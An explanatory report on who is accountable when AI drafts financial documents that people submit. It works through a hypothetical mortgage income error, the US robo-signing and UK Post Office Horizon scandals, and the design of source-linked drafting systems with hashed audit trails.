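# Who answers for documents that AI prepares and a person submits in financial services

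## Roles, records and terms when AI prepares a document and a person submits it

An AI-prepared document is a form, report or file that an AI system wrote or filled in, wholly or partly, before a person submitted it. Financial firms send out many documents under a person's name, such as mortgage applications, advice reports, tax returns and property valuations. The submitter is the person who signs, files or sends the document. The reviewer is the person who checks the AI draft, and is often also the submitter. Software has filled in forms for decades, but generative AI, which produces new text and images, also selects the facts and writes the sentences. A submitter may therefore put their name to statements that nobody at the firm wrote.

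The most recent official UK survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, up from 75% in 2024, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), a legal briefing. The rise is hard to interpret because the mix of firms and the scope of the questions both changed, and the results describe only the firms that took part. A government survey from early 2025 found AI in only 21% of finance and real estate firms, according to the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, also from the UK government. Firm size probably explains much of the gap. Larger firms adopt AI first, and ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the regulators' survey, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of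 England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary.

None of these figures measures AI-prepared documents directly. The closest substitute is the share of generative AI, which made up 56% of the systems that firms reported in 2026. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI) made up 17% of use cases, a related but not identical measure. Worldwide, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) reports that 71% of the financial firms surveyed had adopted generative AI. It also reports that 54% were at least piloting AI in credit underwriting and 52% in customer identity and money-laundering checks. Both kinds of work rely on documents, but the figures include scoring models as well as drafting tools.

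### One application, from payslip to query

Suppose Anna Webb, a hospital technician, applies for a mortgage through a brokerage. She uploads three payslips, six bank statements and a letter from her employer. An AI system reads them, copies values into the lender's application form and drafts a paragraph on her circumstances. Her latest monthly payslip lists £3,100 of basic pay and £600 of overtime. The system treats the £3,700 total as basic pay, multiplies it by twelve and enters a basic salary of £44,400 instead of the correct £37,200.

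A case handler at the brokerage, the reviewer, looks over the form and approves it. The broker, the submitter, ticks a declaration that the contents are true to the best of her knowledge and submits the form. The lender will lend up to four and a half times basic salary, so it offers Webb up to £199,800. With the correct salary figure, the limit would have been £167,400. Fourteen months later the hospital cuts overtime, Webb falls behind on her payments, and an auditor at the lender asks the brokerage where the £44,400 came from.

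### Who may have to answer

The broker made the declaration, and the case handler missed the mistake. The brokerage chose the software and set the case handler's daily number of files, and one of its senior managers runs that part of the business. The software supplier built the system that mixed up overtime and basic pay. Any of them could plausibly have to answer to the auditor, though not all for the same thing.

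The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, separates three words that people tend to use interchangeably. In the OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome, inside or outside the law. Accountability is the expectation that people and organisations will make their systems work properly, explain their decisions and act to improve matters after a bad outcome. Liability generally means adverse legal consequences. The OECD concedes that the meanings overlap and shift between languages. For Webb's form, narrower versions will do:

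- The case handler is *responsible for a task*, checking the income fields.
- The brokerage is *accountable to a regulator* for how it handles applications.
- Whoever must compensate Webb or the lender for a loss is *liable*, and that depends on contracts and on the law of the place.

In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI, without adding new rules. Its consistent message, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), is that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms, technology vendors or large language models. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said in a speech that day that firms should know who is accountable, with senior managers personally responsible for AI systems, as The Legal 500 reports. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a firm should be able to tell the regulator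 who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them. The brokerage therefore needs to name at least one person senior to the case handler.

Regulators, financial firms and AI vendors agree less about who *should* carry the blame for harm from AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked all three. Regulators most often named the regulated financial institution, but only 38% of them did, compared with 18% of firms and 16% of vendors. Firms and vendors preferred to decide case by case (35% and 39%). About a quarter of vendors favoured shared accountability, compared with 9% of regulators. These opinions have no legal force, but they suggest how the supplier will respond when the brokerage contacts it about the £44,400.

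Firms now negotiate liability terms with AI suppliers, Lewis Silkin reports, so the brokerage might recover money from the supplier while still answering to the FCA. In the 2026 UK survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, and 24% did so for systems from outside. For the most important outside systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements, according to The Legal 500. A firm that buys its drafting software may well be accountable for a system it knows mainly from the seller's description.

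### Four ways for the document to be wrong

The £44,400 figure comes from a misreading of the correct payslip. Webb's form could have contained other kinds of error, some easier for a reviewer to find than others.

| Error | What happens in Webb's file | What the reviewer finds in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | The system takes her pay from a payslip for her previous job | The figures match; only the date and the employer's name give the error away |
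| Misread source | The system counts overtime as basic pay | The payslip contradicts the form |
| Fabrication | The system writes that she has a permanent contract, which no document mentions | No passage supports the statement |
| Omission | The system leaves the debts section blank, although £280 a month goes from her account to a car loan | Nothing, because there is no statement to look up |

Fabrication, also called hallucination, gets most of the attention. About 70% of both firms and regulators in the Cambridge survey listed "model hallucinations and unreliable outputs" among their top risks. The survey's list of technical risks has no separate entry for omission, which is arguably harder for a reviewer to catch. Checking each statement on the form against its source will expose a fabrication, and will expose a misreading if the reviewer knows what to look for, but it won't reveal an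 omission such as the car loan. To find that, someone has to read the bank statements looking for debts, which is the work the AI system was supposed to save.

### What a person needs in order to answer

According to guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI, answerability means that competent human authorities must be able to explain and justify, in plain language, both the reasoning behind an AI system's results and the processes that produced them. The broker must therefore be able to tell the auditor why the form gives Webb's basic salary as £44,400 and how the number got there. She and the case handler can do this only under four conditions.

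They need *information*, which means the payslips and a way to see which fields the AI system filled in and from what. They need *time*. A case handler with forty applications in an eight-hour day has twelve minutes for each, and Webb's file might run to sixty pages. They need *competence*, which here means knowing that this lender wants basic pay without overtime. Someone who is good at comparing numbers may not know that rule. They also need the *authority to refuse*, so that a case handler who suspects a problem can hold the file back even if the broker wants it submitted by five o'clock.

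Some firms fail to meet the last of these conditions. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA found some firms had deployed AI tools before setting up governance, and that when risks emerged there was no clear route for escalating issues or challenging decisions. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which an organisation includes a person to tick a box and never builds the system to respect that person's judgement. The supplier can provide much of the information, but the brokerage controls the other three conditions, since it sets the caseload, does the training and decides whether a refusal stands. If it withheld them, holding the case handler responsible for the £44,400 would blame the person with the least power to prevent it.

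The US state of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) requires a responsible person to confirm that the facts are right, that the content suits its purpose and that they would be willing to put their own name to it. Before release, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "I am responsible for this. If this is wrong, it's on me". Agencies must set out what people have to review, who may review it and who gives final approval. For low-risk internal uses, the reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would do harm if wrong, such as names, dates and amounts. A well-designed system should help the reviewer with clear citations and traceable sources.

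The wording binds state executive agencies, not banks or brokers. Measured against the four conditions, it covers information well but doesn't address how long a review should take. In many cases it also allows ordinary approvals, such as sending a document or closing a ticket, to replace a separate log. That is sensible for an internal memo, but in Webb's case the auditor would know that the broker sent the form and have no way to tell whether anyone had opened the payslip. Oregon does ask for more detailed review requirements where an agency flags a use as higher-risk, and a loan application would be a strong candidate for that.

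### Source links, audit trails and attestations

A *source link* connects a statement in the draft to its source fragment, the exact passage, table cell or image region it comes from. Clicking on a salary of £44,400 should open the payslip at the pay lines, whether the system stored that location when it read the page or searched for a match afterwards. A link is *supported* if the fragment contains what the statement claims, and *faithful* if the system drew the statement from that fragment. A link can be one without being the other. If the system guessed a salary correctly and then found a matching payslip, the link would be supported but not faithful, and the reviewer could not tell from it that the system had guessed.

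An *audit trail* is a time-stamped record that lets an outsider reconstruct how people and systems made, changed and approved a document. For the salary field, it might show that version 4.2 of the software entered £44,400 from page one of the March payslip at 10:14, that the case handler opened the form at 11:02 and approved it at 11:04 without opening the payslip, and that the broker submitted it at 11:30. These entries give the figure's *provenance*, its history of sources, systems and people. Without them, the brokerage could not establish whether the AI system made the mistake or the case handler typed it in. The OECD asks for data, processes and decisions to be traceable in this way so that organisations can respond to inquiries. The National Law Review reports that in the UK, the FCA found gaps in auditability and documentation at firms that lacked formal processes to test, challenge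 and approve their uses of AI.

An *attestation* is the submitter's statement that the content is true or that someone checked it, usually with legal consequences if the statement is false. A *sign-off* is the recorded approval of a document for submission. The case handler signed off on Webb's form, and the broker then attested to it. An attestation gives the lender someone to pursue, but it doesn't show that anyone checked the content, because the broker's tick would look the same whether they spent an hour on the file or ten seconds.

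### Approving each output or supervising the process

With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each output before it takes effect, as the case handler did. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts while a person monitors it and can step in. Official usage is looser. The State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) defines human in the loop as active participation in the operation, supervision and decision-making of an automated system, which could cover either arrangement. Under Oregon's documentation standard, sampling may be enough for repetitive work such as AI-assisted text recognition, which leaves most outputs unchecked.

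Manheim and Homewood distinguish *control* from *oversight* by timing and level. Control is operational and happens before or during use, to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of policy and governance, to detect and remedy failures or to create incentives to avoid future ones. They acknowledge that some cases can be described either way, since an inspector at the end of a production line can be seen as part of the system or as an outside check on it. They also warn that a person who merely approves a predetermined decision provides "a veneer of human oversight". Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can weaken an approval step that appears sound.

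The two arrangements catch different errors. Suppose the brokerage sends 2,000 applications a month, and a manager rechecks 100 of them against the payslips. If the system mishandles overtime in one file in ten, about ten of the 100 should contain the error. The manager will see a pattern, while a case handler working through files one at a time could easily take each error for a one-off. The sample probably comes too late to help Webb, whose only protection was the two minutes the case handler spent on her file.

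Most firms in the UK survey still keep a person close to the decision, even where they use AI agents, systems that take actions such as opening files and filling in fields. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that, of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% used agents for decision support, 46% let them act within preset rules, 22% required a person to approve certain actions, and only 2% allowed broad autonomy. According to Lewis Silkin, human approval and checks before deployment were widespread, but only around half of the firms reported ongoing monitoring or periodic review, which is where a fault like the overtime one would show up.

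## Two precedents: foreclosure affidavits and Post Office branch accounts

In two scandals that predate generative AI, people put their names to documents they had not properly checked. Around 2010, employees of US mortgage companies swore to the contents of thousands of court papers a month, mostly without reading them, although the loan records were in their own firms' files. In the UK, from about 2000, the people who ran post office branches had to declare accounts that a computer system had calculated, and they often had no way to find out why the figures were wrong. Likewise, the value of the declaration that the broker ticked on Anna Webb's mortgage form depends on whether the broker could check the form and whether she did.

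### Robo-signing in US foreclosures

In roughly half of US states, a lender has to go to court to foreclose, or take and sell a home because the borrower has stopped paying. Most borrowers never respond to the lawsuit. The lender then asks the judge to decide the case on written evidence, mainly an affidavit, which is a written statement made under oath. The person who signs it usually works for the servicer, the company that collects payments and handles defaults for the loan's owner.

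The signer of a typical foreclosure affidavit swore that they had personal knowledge of the loan from the servicer's records, that the borrower had defaulted and owed a stated sum, and that the attached loan papers were true copies. Personal knowledge required the signer to have looked at the records, but not to have dealt with the borrower. A notary, an official who witnesses signatures, then certified that the signer had sworn the statement in person. A judge with many uncontested cases to decide had little other evidence.

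Lawyers for homeowners discovered how the signing worked by questioning the signers under oath. Jeffrey Stephan, who ran the document-signing team at GMAC Mortgage, a large servicer, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. His counterparts at other companies gave similar testimony.

| Signer | Employer | Volume, by the signer's own estimate | Most time available per document |
|---|---|---|---|
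| Jeffrey Stephan | GMAC Mortgage | About 10,000 a month | 1 minute |
| Renee Hertzler | Bank of America | 7,000 to 8,000 a month | 1.3 to 1.4 minutes |
| Xee Moua | Wells Fargo | Up to 500 a day | 1 minute |
| Beth Cottrell | JPMorgan Chase | About 18,000 a month for a team of eight | 4.5 minutes |

The last column assumes 21 eight-hour days a month with no other work. The estimates include other foreclosure papers as well as affidavits, and four witnesses are too few to establish a rate for the whole industry. Volume alone doesn't explain how little time signers spent on each document. Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank testified in 2009 that she signed about 750 documents a week and spent no more than 30 seconds on each, although that volume would have allowed her more than three minutes.

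Some of Stephan's testimony came from the case of Nicolle Bradbury, a Maine homeowner whose lawyer questioned him in June 2010. Stephan agreed that he knew nothing about the contents of the affidavits he signed except the figures, the borrower's name and whether he had authority to sign. He did not sign in front of the notary. The trial judge found that the affidavit in Bradbury's case was filed in bad faith and ordered the plaintiff, the government-backed mortgage company Fannie Mae, to pay her legal costs. Maine's highest court upheld that order in 2011 and described the affidavit as "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice". It also upheld the trial judge's refusal to hold anyone in contempt of court.

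By then the practice, which reporters called robo-signing, had become a national scandal. GMAC, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America suspended foreclosures in some or all states in the autumn of 2010. New York's chief judge responded by requiring a second attestation, this one from the lender's lawyer. From October 2010 the lawyer had to affirm that they had contacted a named employee of the lender, who had personally reviewed the records and confirmed that the court papers were accurate. New foreclosure filings in the state fell sharply, which suggests that many lenders could not check the papers as fast as they had been filing them.

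The Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators then examined 14 servicers and about 2,800 loan files to see how much harm the false affidavits had done. Their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices*, published in April 2011, reported serious weaknesses in how servicers prepared documents and staffed their foreclosure departments. It also reported that the borrowers in the files were seriously behind on their payments, and that servicers generally had the papers to prove their right to foreclose. A small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had filed for bankruptcy.

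Servicers could take this as support for their claim that the affidavits were a technical problem, because most of what the employees swore to was apparently true. But the examiners did not reconstruct each loan's full payment history, so they could have missed borrowers whose default began with a servicer's bookkeeping error. Those borrowers most needed someone to open the file. A signer who doesn't look will produce the same affidavit whether the loan's records are right or wrong, so the judge can't tell from the affidavit if there is an error.

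Finding the errors afterwards was very expensive. The regulators ordered the 14 servicers to hire independent consultants to review foreclosures from 2009 and 2010. In January 2013, after the consultants' bills had passed a billion dollars, the regulators ended the case-by-case review for ten servicers, which agreed to provide $8.5 billion instead. Only $3.3 billion of that was direct payments, which went to borrowers without anyone establishing what had gone wrong in each case.

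The larger settlement came on 9 February 2012, when the Justice Department, other federal agencies and 49 state attorneys general announced an agreement with five servicers: Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Ally Financial, GMAC's parent company. The official value was $25 billion, of which about $5 billion was cash for federal and state governments and for borrowers. The rest was relief, such as cutting what borrowers owed, for which the banks earned credit under a formula. People who had lost their homes between 2008 and 2011 shared about $1.5 billion of the cash, or roughly $1,480 for each person who claimed. The agreement also covered other failings, including the mishandling of requests to modify loans, so the total does not reflect false affidavits alone.

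The court orders that put the settlement into effect required anyone signing an affidavit for these servicers to first review reliable evidence of the default and the debt. They also barred the servicers from paying staff or contractors by volume in ways that encouraged haste. That second rule addressed a cause the signers did not control. Stephan could open GMAC's loan records, but GMAC had assigned him 10,000 documents a month to sign.

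Staff at DocX, which processed mortgage papers for servicers, went further and signed other people's names, and notaries certified the signatures as genuine. Its former president, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty to fraud and was sentenced to five years in prison in 2013.

### Horizon and the branch accounts

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run post office branches under contract. The state-owned Post Office began installing a new accounting system, Horizon, in their branches in about September 1999, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry. The supplier was a company that became part of Fujitsu. Some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that bugs in Horizon could make a branch appear to have lost money when it had not.

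At the end of each accounting period, a subpostmaster counted the branch's cash and stock and entered the totals. Horizon compared them with the amounts it had calculated from the recorded transactions, and any missing cash appeared as a shortfall. The subpostmaster then had to complete a Branch Trading Statement, a monthly account to the Post Office, before the branch could move into the next period. *High Court rules on key contractual issues in Post Office Group Litigation*, by the law firm Walker Morris, explains that this meant choosing "accept now" even for disputed items. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, so a subpostmaster who disagreed had to ring a helpline.

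Suppose Horizon showed a £2,000 loss that had never happened. A subpostmaster who accepted the figure owed the Post Office £2,000. One who hid the gap by declaring cash that wasn't in the safe had signed a false account, which is a crime. One who did neither could not open the next accounting period.

Jo Hamilton, who ran a shop and post office in a Hampshire village, was in this position. She rang the helpline about a shortfall, followed the instructions and saw the figure on her screen double. According to the BBC, the Post Office wrongly prosecuted her in 2006 over a shortfall of £36,000. She pleaded guilty to false accounting, and in return the Post Office dropped a charge of theft. Her conviction therefore rested on her own declarations of the branch's accounts.

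In March 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled on the subpostmasters' contracts in a group case brought by Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, and about 550 others (Fraser 2019, *Judgment (No.3) "Common Issues"*). Clause 12 of the older contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and for losses their assistants caused. The Post Office argued that this made them liable for nearly any shortfall, but Fraser held that it had to show fault, according to a summary by the legal database Casemine. A later contract said that the subpostmaster would bear losses however they occurred, with a narrow exception for some crimes by outsiders. Fraser held that this clause was unreasonable and so unenforceable.

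Fraser also ruled on the legal effect of the monthly declaration. In general, when an agent and the business they act for have agreed an account, the agent has to prove any mistake in it. He held that a Branch Trading Statement was not an agreed account for any period in which the subpostmaster had reported a dispute to the helpline, so, as Walker Morris notes, subpostmasters did not have to prove that a statement they had signed was wrong. He also read further duties into the contracts, including a duty on the Post Office to investigate apparent shortfalls fairly before demanding payment.

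In its *Draft Grounds of Appeal*, the Post Office objected that the ruling affected 11,000 serving subpostmasters and that it could no longer rely on the truth of their monthly statements. The objection has some force, because a business whose cash sits in thousands of shops needs someone in each shop to account for it. But subpostmasters could vouch only for the cash they had counted, and the amount that should have been there came from Horizon. The Court of Appeal refused the Post Office permission to appeal.

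**Who could see the data.** A subpostmaster could print reports of recent transactions, but these went back only 42 days in the first version of Horizon and 60 days in the second. Fujitsu held the full audit data, a protected record of the transactions and events at every branch. The Post Office could request extracts, up to a yearly limit in its contract with Fujitsu, but subpostmasters could not get them directly. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office denied for years.

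Horizon therefore had a fairly detailed audit trail. The subpostmasters needed it to defend themselves, but their opponent, the Post Office, controlled access to it. One fault that the parties examined in court occurred in 2015 at the Dalmellington branch in Scotland. An employee was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash when the screen failed to move on, and she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the branch appeared to be missing £24,000. The repeated entries were easy to spot in that case, but other bugs left no such clue on a branch's own reports.

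In December 2019 Fraser gave a second ruling, this time on Horizon itself. He found that bugs, errors and defects in the system could cause shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. He considered the original version, which branches used until 2010, not remotely robust, and he found significant faults in its replacement too. He compared the Post Office's insistence on Horizon's reliability to "maintaining that the earth is flat". He thought the version adopted in 2017 was far more robust, but the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has since cast some doubt on that, citing evidence from Fujitsu and from postmasters who use it.

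The Post Office settled the group case for £57.75 million before the court could try each claimant's losses. Fraser had established that Horizon could have caused the claimants' shortfalls, but for many branches nobody has established which ones it caused.

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 700 branch managers based on Horizon's figures, and prosecutors wrongly prosecuted around 1,000 people, according to Rowe in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. The figure of 700 probably covers only the Post Office's own prosecutions, since the Crown Prosecution Service and the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland also brought cases. Courts probably acquitted about 7.5% of defendants, by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's estimate, so 1,000 prosecutions would have led to roughly 925 convictions. The Post Office wrongly pursued many thousands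 more people under their contracts.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Hamilton's, after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute, because dealing with them one at a time would have taken years. By 30 September 2026, 14,000 claimants had received a total of more than £1.7 billion, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*.

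### The presumption that computers work

The law of evidence in England and Wales also made it harder for defendants to challenge Horizon. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to prove that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the rule in 1999, largely because it had become impractical as ordinary records moved onto computers. The repeal took effect in 2000, just as the Post Office was installing Horizon. Since then, courts have assumed that a computer was working properly until someone produces evidence that it wasn't, a common law presumption set out in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

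A defendant can rebut the presumption. The Expert Witness Institute (EWI) explains that if the defence shows the software may not have been working correctly, the side relying on the evidence has to prove that it was. But a subpostmaster who had never seen the audit data or Fujitsu's list of known bugs had little evidence of a fault beyond the shortfall itself, which the prosecution explained as theft. The Post Office was also the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, so the organisation seeking the conviction also knew the most about the evidence against Horizon.

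In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. According to the EWI, it wants any reform to cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. That line could be hard to draw for Webb's mortgage form. The log entry showing that the case handler approved the form at 11:04 looks like recorded evidence. The £44,400 salary, which the AI system worked out from a payslip, looks more like generated evidence. Yet both could be in the same log, and the brokerage might rely on both if the lender accused it of fraud.

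Respondents disagreed more about the remedy than about the problem. BCS, the professional body for IT, told the ministry that the presumption was increasingly unfit, according to Computer Weekly. Probable Futures, a group of academics, proposed moving the burden of proof onto prosecutors and developers, citing the subpostmasters' inability to rebut the presumption. Stephen Mason, a former lawyer and long-standing critic of the rule, preferred a regularly updated code of practice for judges and lawyers. Fraser has said there is no simple replacement. Returning to section 69 would bring back the difficulty of proving that every till and breath-testing machine worked, even where nobody doubts it. A narrower rule might require prosecutors to hand over error logs and known faults whenever a case depends on a system's calculation, which would at least have given the subpostmasters some basis for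 challenging the presumption. The consultation closed in April 2025, and the presumption apparently still applied in December 2026.

### What the inquiry has found so far

The first volume of the inquiry's final report, from July 2025, deals mainly with the harm to victims and their compensation. Williams also concluded in it that a number of senior and less senior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon could produce errors, and that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He described the conduct of the Post Office and Fujitsu as wholly unacceptable, but the law does not allow a public inquiry to decide who is criminally or civilly liable.

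Williams has yet to publish his detailed account of who knew what. In July 2026 he said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that the remaining five volumes would appear together and were "still some months away", partly because he must warn those he intends to criticise and consider their replies. The volumes had not appeared by the end of November, 26 years after the Post Office began prosecuting subpostmasters using Horizon data. Rowe reports that police were then focusing on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution, but had not yet submitted files for a decision on charges.

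### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. An operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" by taking the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the technological system. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, where public attention settled on the operators and pilots more than on the design of the systems they were using.

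The idea has three parts to test against the two cases: the person had little control, they were blamed anyway, and the blame shielded the system or those behind it.

Horizon fits all three. The subpostmasters could not see the data or correct the software. They lost money, jobs and in some cases their liberty, and each conviction seemed to confirm that Horizon was reliable, making the next easier to obtain. If anything, Elish's term is too mild here, because it describes a tendency to misplace blame that can occur without anyone intending it. At the Post Office, employees who knew or should have known about the errors kept asserting that the losses were real, and the contracts and the presumption about computers helped them do it.

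Some subpostmasters may have made mistakes or even stolen money, and bugs in the system do not prove that every shortfall was false. This makes the lack of data more serious, because without the data neither side could tell a real loss from a false one.

Robo-signing fits much less well. The signers had limited control over their workload, and the label "robo-signer" shamed low-level employees with quotas. But they could have opened the loan records or refused to swear that they had. The blame also mostly moved upwards. Fannie Mae paid Bradbury's costs, the five servicers paid the settlement, and the best-known prison sentence went to a company president. Holding signers partly responsible for swearing to something they had not read does not seem to misplace the blame. US courts similarly refuse to excuse taxpayers who blame tax software for errors on returns they signed.

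Part of the difference comes from who the signers worked for. Stephan was an employee, so his false affidavit was also GMAC's, and a court could make the company's side pay for it. Subpostmasters were independent contractors whose agreements passed losses on to them. Employment status could matter in the same way for people who submit AI-prepared documents. If the broker on Webb's application is an employee, the lender will probably look first to the brokerage. If she is self-employed and works under a larger network's licence, using drafting software that the network chose, her contract may leave her with the loss. In that case, she should find out before she signs whether she can get the software's records without the network's permission.

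## Drafting systems that link each statement to its source

A broker can get records only from drafting software that keeps them. A language model normally outputs plain text, which doesn't show which payslip a salary came from, or whether it came from a payslip at all. A source-linked drafting system records the source of each statement as it drafts, then logs what people do with the draft. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published documentation for one such feature, which covers the middle of this process. A firm that wants to cover the whole process has to build the rest or buy it elsewhere.

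### From uploaded file to sealed record

The software first splits each source document into fragments, usually sentences or table rows. It gives each fragment an identifier and records its file, page and character position. It also computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the text that changes if anyone alters even one character.

Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes a feature that splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. A citation to plain text gives the character positions where the passage starts and ends, while a citation to a PDF gives the quoted sentence and only a page number. Developers can also divide the text into blocks themselves and get back a block number, which a firm could look up in its own table of positions and hashes. The feature cannot cite images, or scans that contain no extractable text. A payslip photographed on a phone therefore needs text recognition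 first, and the firm should keep the photograph because the recognition software may misread a digit before the model receives the text.

A mortgage file may be short enough to give to the model whole. With longer files, the system searches for the fragments that best match the field or question and passes on only those, so the model can't cite a letter that the search missed. The search method matters particularly for financial reports. *FinRAGBench-V* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested search tools on about 112,000 pages of financial documents and found that tools working on page images beat those working on text alone, which lose information from charts and tables.

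The model then writes the draft and attaches to each statement a pointer to its source. In Anthropic's feature, software turns each pointer into the quoted words and their position, but the model writes the statement, which can differ from the quotation. For forms, Anthropic recommends asking for one line per field, with a citation for each, and converting the lines into data afterwards. If the prompt allows only JSON, a common format for structured data, the response may contain few citations or none. Developers have to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the feature guarantees neither.

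The second check has two parts, and the easier one is confirming that the cited fragment exists. Anthropic states that its citation feature will not cite a document or location that the developer did not supply. Without such a closed list, models often invent sources. In the *GhostCite* (2026) tests, 50.29% of 331,809 academic references generated by language models were invalid.

Checking whether the fragment supports the statement is harder, even for a number, because a matching figure can be for the wrong year, company or kind of income. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, built a checker that compares a claim with a source only after matching the company, reporting period, definition, accounting basis and units. It labels the claim verified, partially verified, unverified, refuted or not applicable. People reviewed 200 of the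 "refuted" labels and agreed with 94%. A submitter would depend more on the "verified" labels, but the preprint has blank placeholders where the audit results for those labels should be.

The reviewer now opens the draft, and the system logs which links they open, what they change and when they approve. *Human supervision and oversight*, published by FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, lists the actions reviewers need to be able to take: inspect, approve, correct and override. Experiments can test whether reviewers open the links at all.

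When the submitter sends the form, the software computes a final hash over the form, the links and the log. Each log entry can also include the hash of the previous entry, so that changing an early entry changes every later hash. Only someone who holds a copy of the final hash can detect tampering this way. A brokerage with the only copy could rewrite the log and recompute every hash, so the lender and the submitter should each receive a copy of the final hash at submission. A subpostmaster with such a copy could at least have shown that someone had altered the branch's records afterwards.

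### One field: annual income 48,200

Suppose the brokerage that handled Anna Webb's application installs such a system. Another applicant, Daniel Osei, uploads two letters from his employer. The system reads the older one and enters an annual income of £46,500. The case handler opens the link, notices the date at the top of the page and changes the figure to £48,200. The record then holds both versions, shown here with invented values and shortened hashes.

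| | Draft | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 46,500 | 48,200 |
| Source file | Employer's letter, 3 February 2025 | Employer's letter, 9 November 2026 |
| Page and characters | Page 1, 412 to 447 | Page 1, 418 to 453 |
| Source fragment | His basic annual salary is £46,500. | His basic annual salary is £48,200. |
| Hash of fragment | 7c1e…a904 | e35b…60d2 |
| Produced by | Model claude-opus-5-5, prompt version 12 | P. Nair, case handler |
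| Time on 2 December 2026 | 10:14:08 | 11:03:41 |
| Reason | None | Newer letter in file |

The log also shows that Nair opened the first link at 11:02:55 and approved the form at 11:06:10, and that the broker submitted it at 11:30:02. To test the final figure, an auditor can extract characters 418 to 453 from the stored letter (counting from zero and stopping before 453), recompute the hash and compare it with the record. A match means the sentence is the one Nair relied on. The prompt version matters as well as the model, because the brokerage may have changed its instructions since, for example by adding a rule to prefer the newest letter.

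The old letter did give his salary as £46,500, so the link in the draft was supported, and a check that compared only the number with the fragment would have passed it. Nair caught the mistake from the date, which was outside the fragment, so a link should open the whole page with the fragment highlighted.

A simpler system might let Nair type the new salary over the old one and leave the link unchanged. The salary on the form would then be correct, but the link would open a letter with a different figure, and the auditor might conclude that the brokerage had inflated Osei's income. The software should keep an edited value pending until the person selects a new fragment or records another source, such as a phone call to the employer.

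### A field the system calculates

Osei's form also asks what share of his income goes on debt. His bank statements show car loan payments of £280 a month, and his credit report shows card payments of £120 a month. The calculation is:

(280 + 120) × 12 ÷ 48,200 = 10.0%

No document in the file contains this percentage, so a link to any one passage would not support it. The record needs links to the three inputs, each with its own source, and to the formula, with its version number and rounding rule. It also needs a link to the lender's rule on which debts count, because a reviewer could confirm every input and still not know whether to count a student loan. The links should point to the input fields, not to copies of the numbers. When Nair corrected the salary, the percentage fell from 10.3% to 10.0%, and software that had stored only the result would have kept the old figure.

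*FinLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar structure for written analysis. Its test has 1,008 questions, each about the quarterly reports of two US companies, and finance experts annotated the answers clause by clause. Each clause carries the paragraphs that support it, any financial concepts it relies on and, if it includes a calculation, a short program that reproduces the number. Models taking the test must produce both the answers and these attributions. GPT-4o's programs ran only 26.3% of the time when it wrote the answer and its attributions together, and 29.8% when it could see the errors and try again.

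GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models write much better code. For a standard form, though, the firm can write the formula once as ordinary code and test it, so the model only has to find the inputs. The reviewer then only has to check the three numbers, not the arithmetic.

### A common vocabulary: W3C PROV

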